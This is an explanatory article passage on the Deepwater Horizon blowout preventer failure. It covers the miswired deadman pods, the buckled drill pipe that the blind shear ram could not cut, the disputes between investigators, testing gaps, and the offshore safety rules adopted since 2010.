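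The explosion probably caused all three losses, the situation the deadman was designed for. The board concluded that the blind shear ram began to close soon afterwards.

### How a flat battery made up for a wiring mistake

Neither pod was in working order that night. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes these faults falsely indicated that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod then connected its 27-volt battery to the sensors that checked for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and the sensors drained the battery before the accident. Both of the pod's computers needed that battery to open the valves, so neither could open them.

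In the yellow pod, someone had reversed the wires to one of the two coils on the valve that fed the blind shear ram. When both coils received current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut, so it could open only if one coil failed.

One coil probably failed because one of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries was nearly flat. The battery failed in later tests at about 21 degrees Celsius, and batteries deliver less power in the cold. The water at the seabed was near 2 degrees, though heat from the electronics may have kept the inside of the pod at about 16. With one computer dead, the other could power its coil unopposed and open the valve. If someone had replaced the battery without fixing the wiring, the deadman would most likely not have worked.

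This account rests on tests done after the accident. On land, investigators ran the yellow pod's deadman sequence three times, and the ram closed each time, but late on the first run. The board infers that the battery ran out during that run, which let the other coil open the valve. To check, it miswired a similar valve, which stayed shut with both coils powered and opened when one lost power.

When a ship raised the yellow pod in May 2010, the valve would not open, which seems at first to contradict the board's account. The result would fit that account if both coils had power that day, either from the test equipment or because the battery had regained a little voltage after a rest, as such batteries can. Earlier investigators had trusted a switch on their test equipment that was supposed to select one coil or both. Later tests showed that it did the reverse, so the board had to reinterpret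 many of the first results.

### Why the ram could not seal the well

The blind shear ram could cut a pipe that stood in the middle of the opening. Investigators who examined the stack found that the pipe had bent to one side, with part of it outside the blades. The ram crushed that part instead of cutting it, and could not close fully.

The board attributes the bend to effective compression. When the crew closed the pipe ram, it trapped the well's pressure below. But the drill pipe passed through the ram, so the same pressure acted inside the pipe above the ram. Outside that part of the pipe was only the fluid in the riser, whose pressure was falling as it escaped onto the rig.

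No pipe is perfectly straight. In a slight bend, the wall on the outer side of the curve is a little longer than the wall on the inner side, so pressure from within pushes harder on it and bends the pipe further. Engineers add this effect to any force along the pipe. If *F* is the force squeezing the pipe from its ends, *p* is pressure and *A* is area, the effective compression is

C = F + *p*(inside) × *A*(bore) − *p*(outside) × *A*(whole pipe).

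Suppose the bore has an area of 0.011 square metres and the whole pipe 0.015, with 400 bar inside and 50 bar outside. Even with nothing pressing on its ends, the pipe behaves as if the force on it were

40,000,000 × 0.011 − 5,000,000 × 0.015 = 365,000 newtons,

about the weight of 37 tonnes. Weight hanging from the pipe pulls it straight and makes *F* negative, so the outcome depends on the balance. The board's computer model, which used estimates of the real forces, gave a buckled pipe.

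According to the board, the stop then made matters worse. The pipe ram had sealed the well a few minutes earlier, but the half-closed shear ram punctured the pressurised pipe and let the oil and gas out again. The earlier seal might not have lasted anyway, since the pipe still led up to a burning rig. The deadman had carried out its sequence, but the hazard continued because the shear ram was not designed to cut a pipe in that position.

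The blind shear ram also might not have cut the pipe that the crew used for most of the drilling. That pipe was 6⅝ inches across, while the pipe in the stack on the day of the accident was 5½ inches (14 centimetres). The larger size was more than the ram could reliably cut, according to Cameron's current guidance, and emails show that at least one senior supervisor knew this. The ram had cut pipe of that size once, in 2003, which is weak evidence that it would do so again. The crew's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram first and then seal the well with the blind shear ram. People on the rig could order that sequence, but the deadman could fire only the blind shear ram.

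If the annular preventer had sealed, the ram probably could not have cut even a centred 5½-inch pipe. The trapped pressure would have pushed back on the ram with more force than the accumulators could overcome.

### Where the investigations disagree

An earlier investigation by Det Norske Veritas, a contractor to the Interior Department, concluded that the force of the rushing oil had buckled the pipe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pipe kept blowout preventer from stopping BP oil spill, report says* (2011). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that the flow alone was too weak to do this. The board found it unlikely that the pipe had buckled under its own weight after losing its support on the rig, but could not rule this out, partly because BP and Cameron did not supply the performance data it had requested.

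The date the blind shear ram closed is also disputed. About 33 hours after the explosions, a remotely operated underwater vehicle triggered a separate device called the autoshear, which also closes the ram. Offshore's *Buckled pipe at core of Macondo event says US Chemical Safety Board* (2014) reports that the board puts the closing on the night of the accident, while other assessments put it at around the time the autoshear was triggered. Drilling Contractor reported that earlier investigations had assumed the pipe bent days into the blowout. Video from the seabed is evidence that the ram moved on 22 April, but it could have closed partway on the 20th and then moved again.

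Transocean argued instead that the blue pod fired the deadman successfully and that the pod's battery ran down afterwards. BP denied that the deadman had worked at all. Its spokesman Geoff Morrell said the board's explanation was "based on flawed assumptions", according to Fort Worth Business Press' *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*.

The board had test results that most earlier investigators lacked, and its account explains the late closing in the first test on land. But that account depends on a battery having failed on a particular night, when no data were reaching the shore. The companies also had money at stake in who was blamed. The faulty wiring and the off-centre pipe are physical findings that hold whichever date is right.

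### Why nobody found the faults

The crew tested the blind shear ram regularly, but normally with the low-pressure circuit, at 1,500 pounds per square inch (about 100 bar). The deadman used a separate circuit at 4,000 pounds per square inch, with its own valve. The ram could therefore pass every routine test even if the valve used in an emergency could not open properly.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's engineers found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman before the blowout preventer was lowered to the Macondo well or while it was there. Neither US rules nor industry practice required such a test. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that these systems had practically no diagnostics, so the first sign of a fault would be a failure to work when needed. The crew could not check the charge of the deadman's batteries from the rig.

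A test of the whole deadman might have missed the faults too, because one working computer was enough to pass it. Suppose each of the four computers has a one in ten chance of being out of order, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

but all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. A crew that tests them together will almost always see a pass, and may never learn that it is relying on the last good computer. The rig's control system gave the crew no way to test the four separately.

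Cameron's factory test checked each computer separately. The tester removed electrical power and communications, waited 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happened, and then removed hydraulic pressure. The deadman had to fire within 15 seconds. The tester then repeated the test in the opposite order. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, neither pod's wiring could have passed the test.

A much simpler check, powering the valve's two coils together, would have caught the reversed coil. Cameron and Transocean both had instructions for running this test on a rebuilt valve. Transocean had probably rebuilt this valve on the rig, but the board found no record that anyone had done the test. The board suggested colour-coded plugs or, better still, a connector that fits only one way.

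### The rules since 2010

After the accident, the United States began to require a deadman on rigs that, like Deepwater Horizon, hold their position with thrusters. Operators had to test it on the rig and again after first installing the stack on a well. An independent party had to verify that the blind shear ram could cut pipe against the highest pressure expected at the surface.

In June 2014 the board warned that a stack with the same hidden faults could still pass the required tests, because neither the regulations nor the American Petroleum Institute's industry standard required separate tests of the redundant systems. The board asked the institute to add such tests or some form of monitoring to its standard.

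Another possible remedy was to fit a second blind shear ram. BP promised to fit two on its rigs held in place by thrusters, while a British review panel preferred to base the number on each well's risks. The board listed reasons why a second ram might not help. The first ram could trap a bent pipe against the side, leaving it off-centre for the second ram too. The accumulators may also hold too little fluid for both, and on Deepwater Horizon the deadman could power only one of the two shear rams.

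In 2016 the Interior Department issued a broader rule that required two shear rams on seabed stacks. It also required a way to centre the pipe between the blades and a way for the crew to monitor the pods' batteries, which addressed two of the weaknesses at Macondo. The department loosened parts of the rule in 2019 and tightened some of it again in 2023.

The Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus in July 2026. After the spill, the government had separated the staff who lease the seabed from those who enforce safety. Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses key post-spill reforms, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. A merger does not by itself change what a rig must test, but it may affect how strictly inspectors enforce the rules. In August the department also proposed changes to its rules for exploratory drilling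 in the Arctic, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. The proposal does not cover the Gulf of Mexico, where the Macondo well was.
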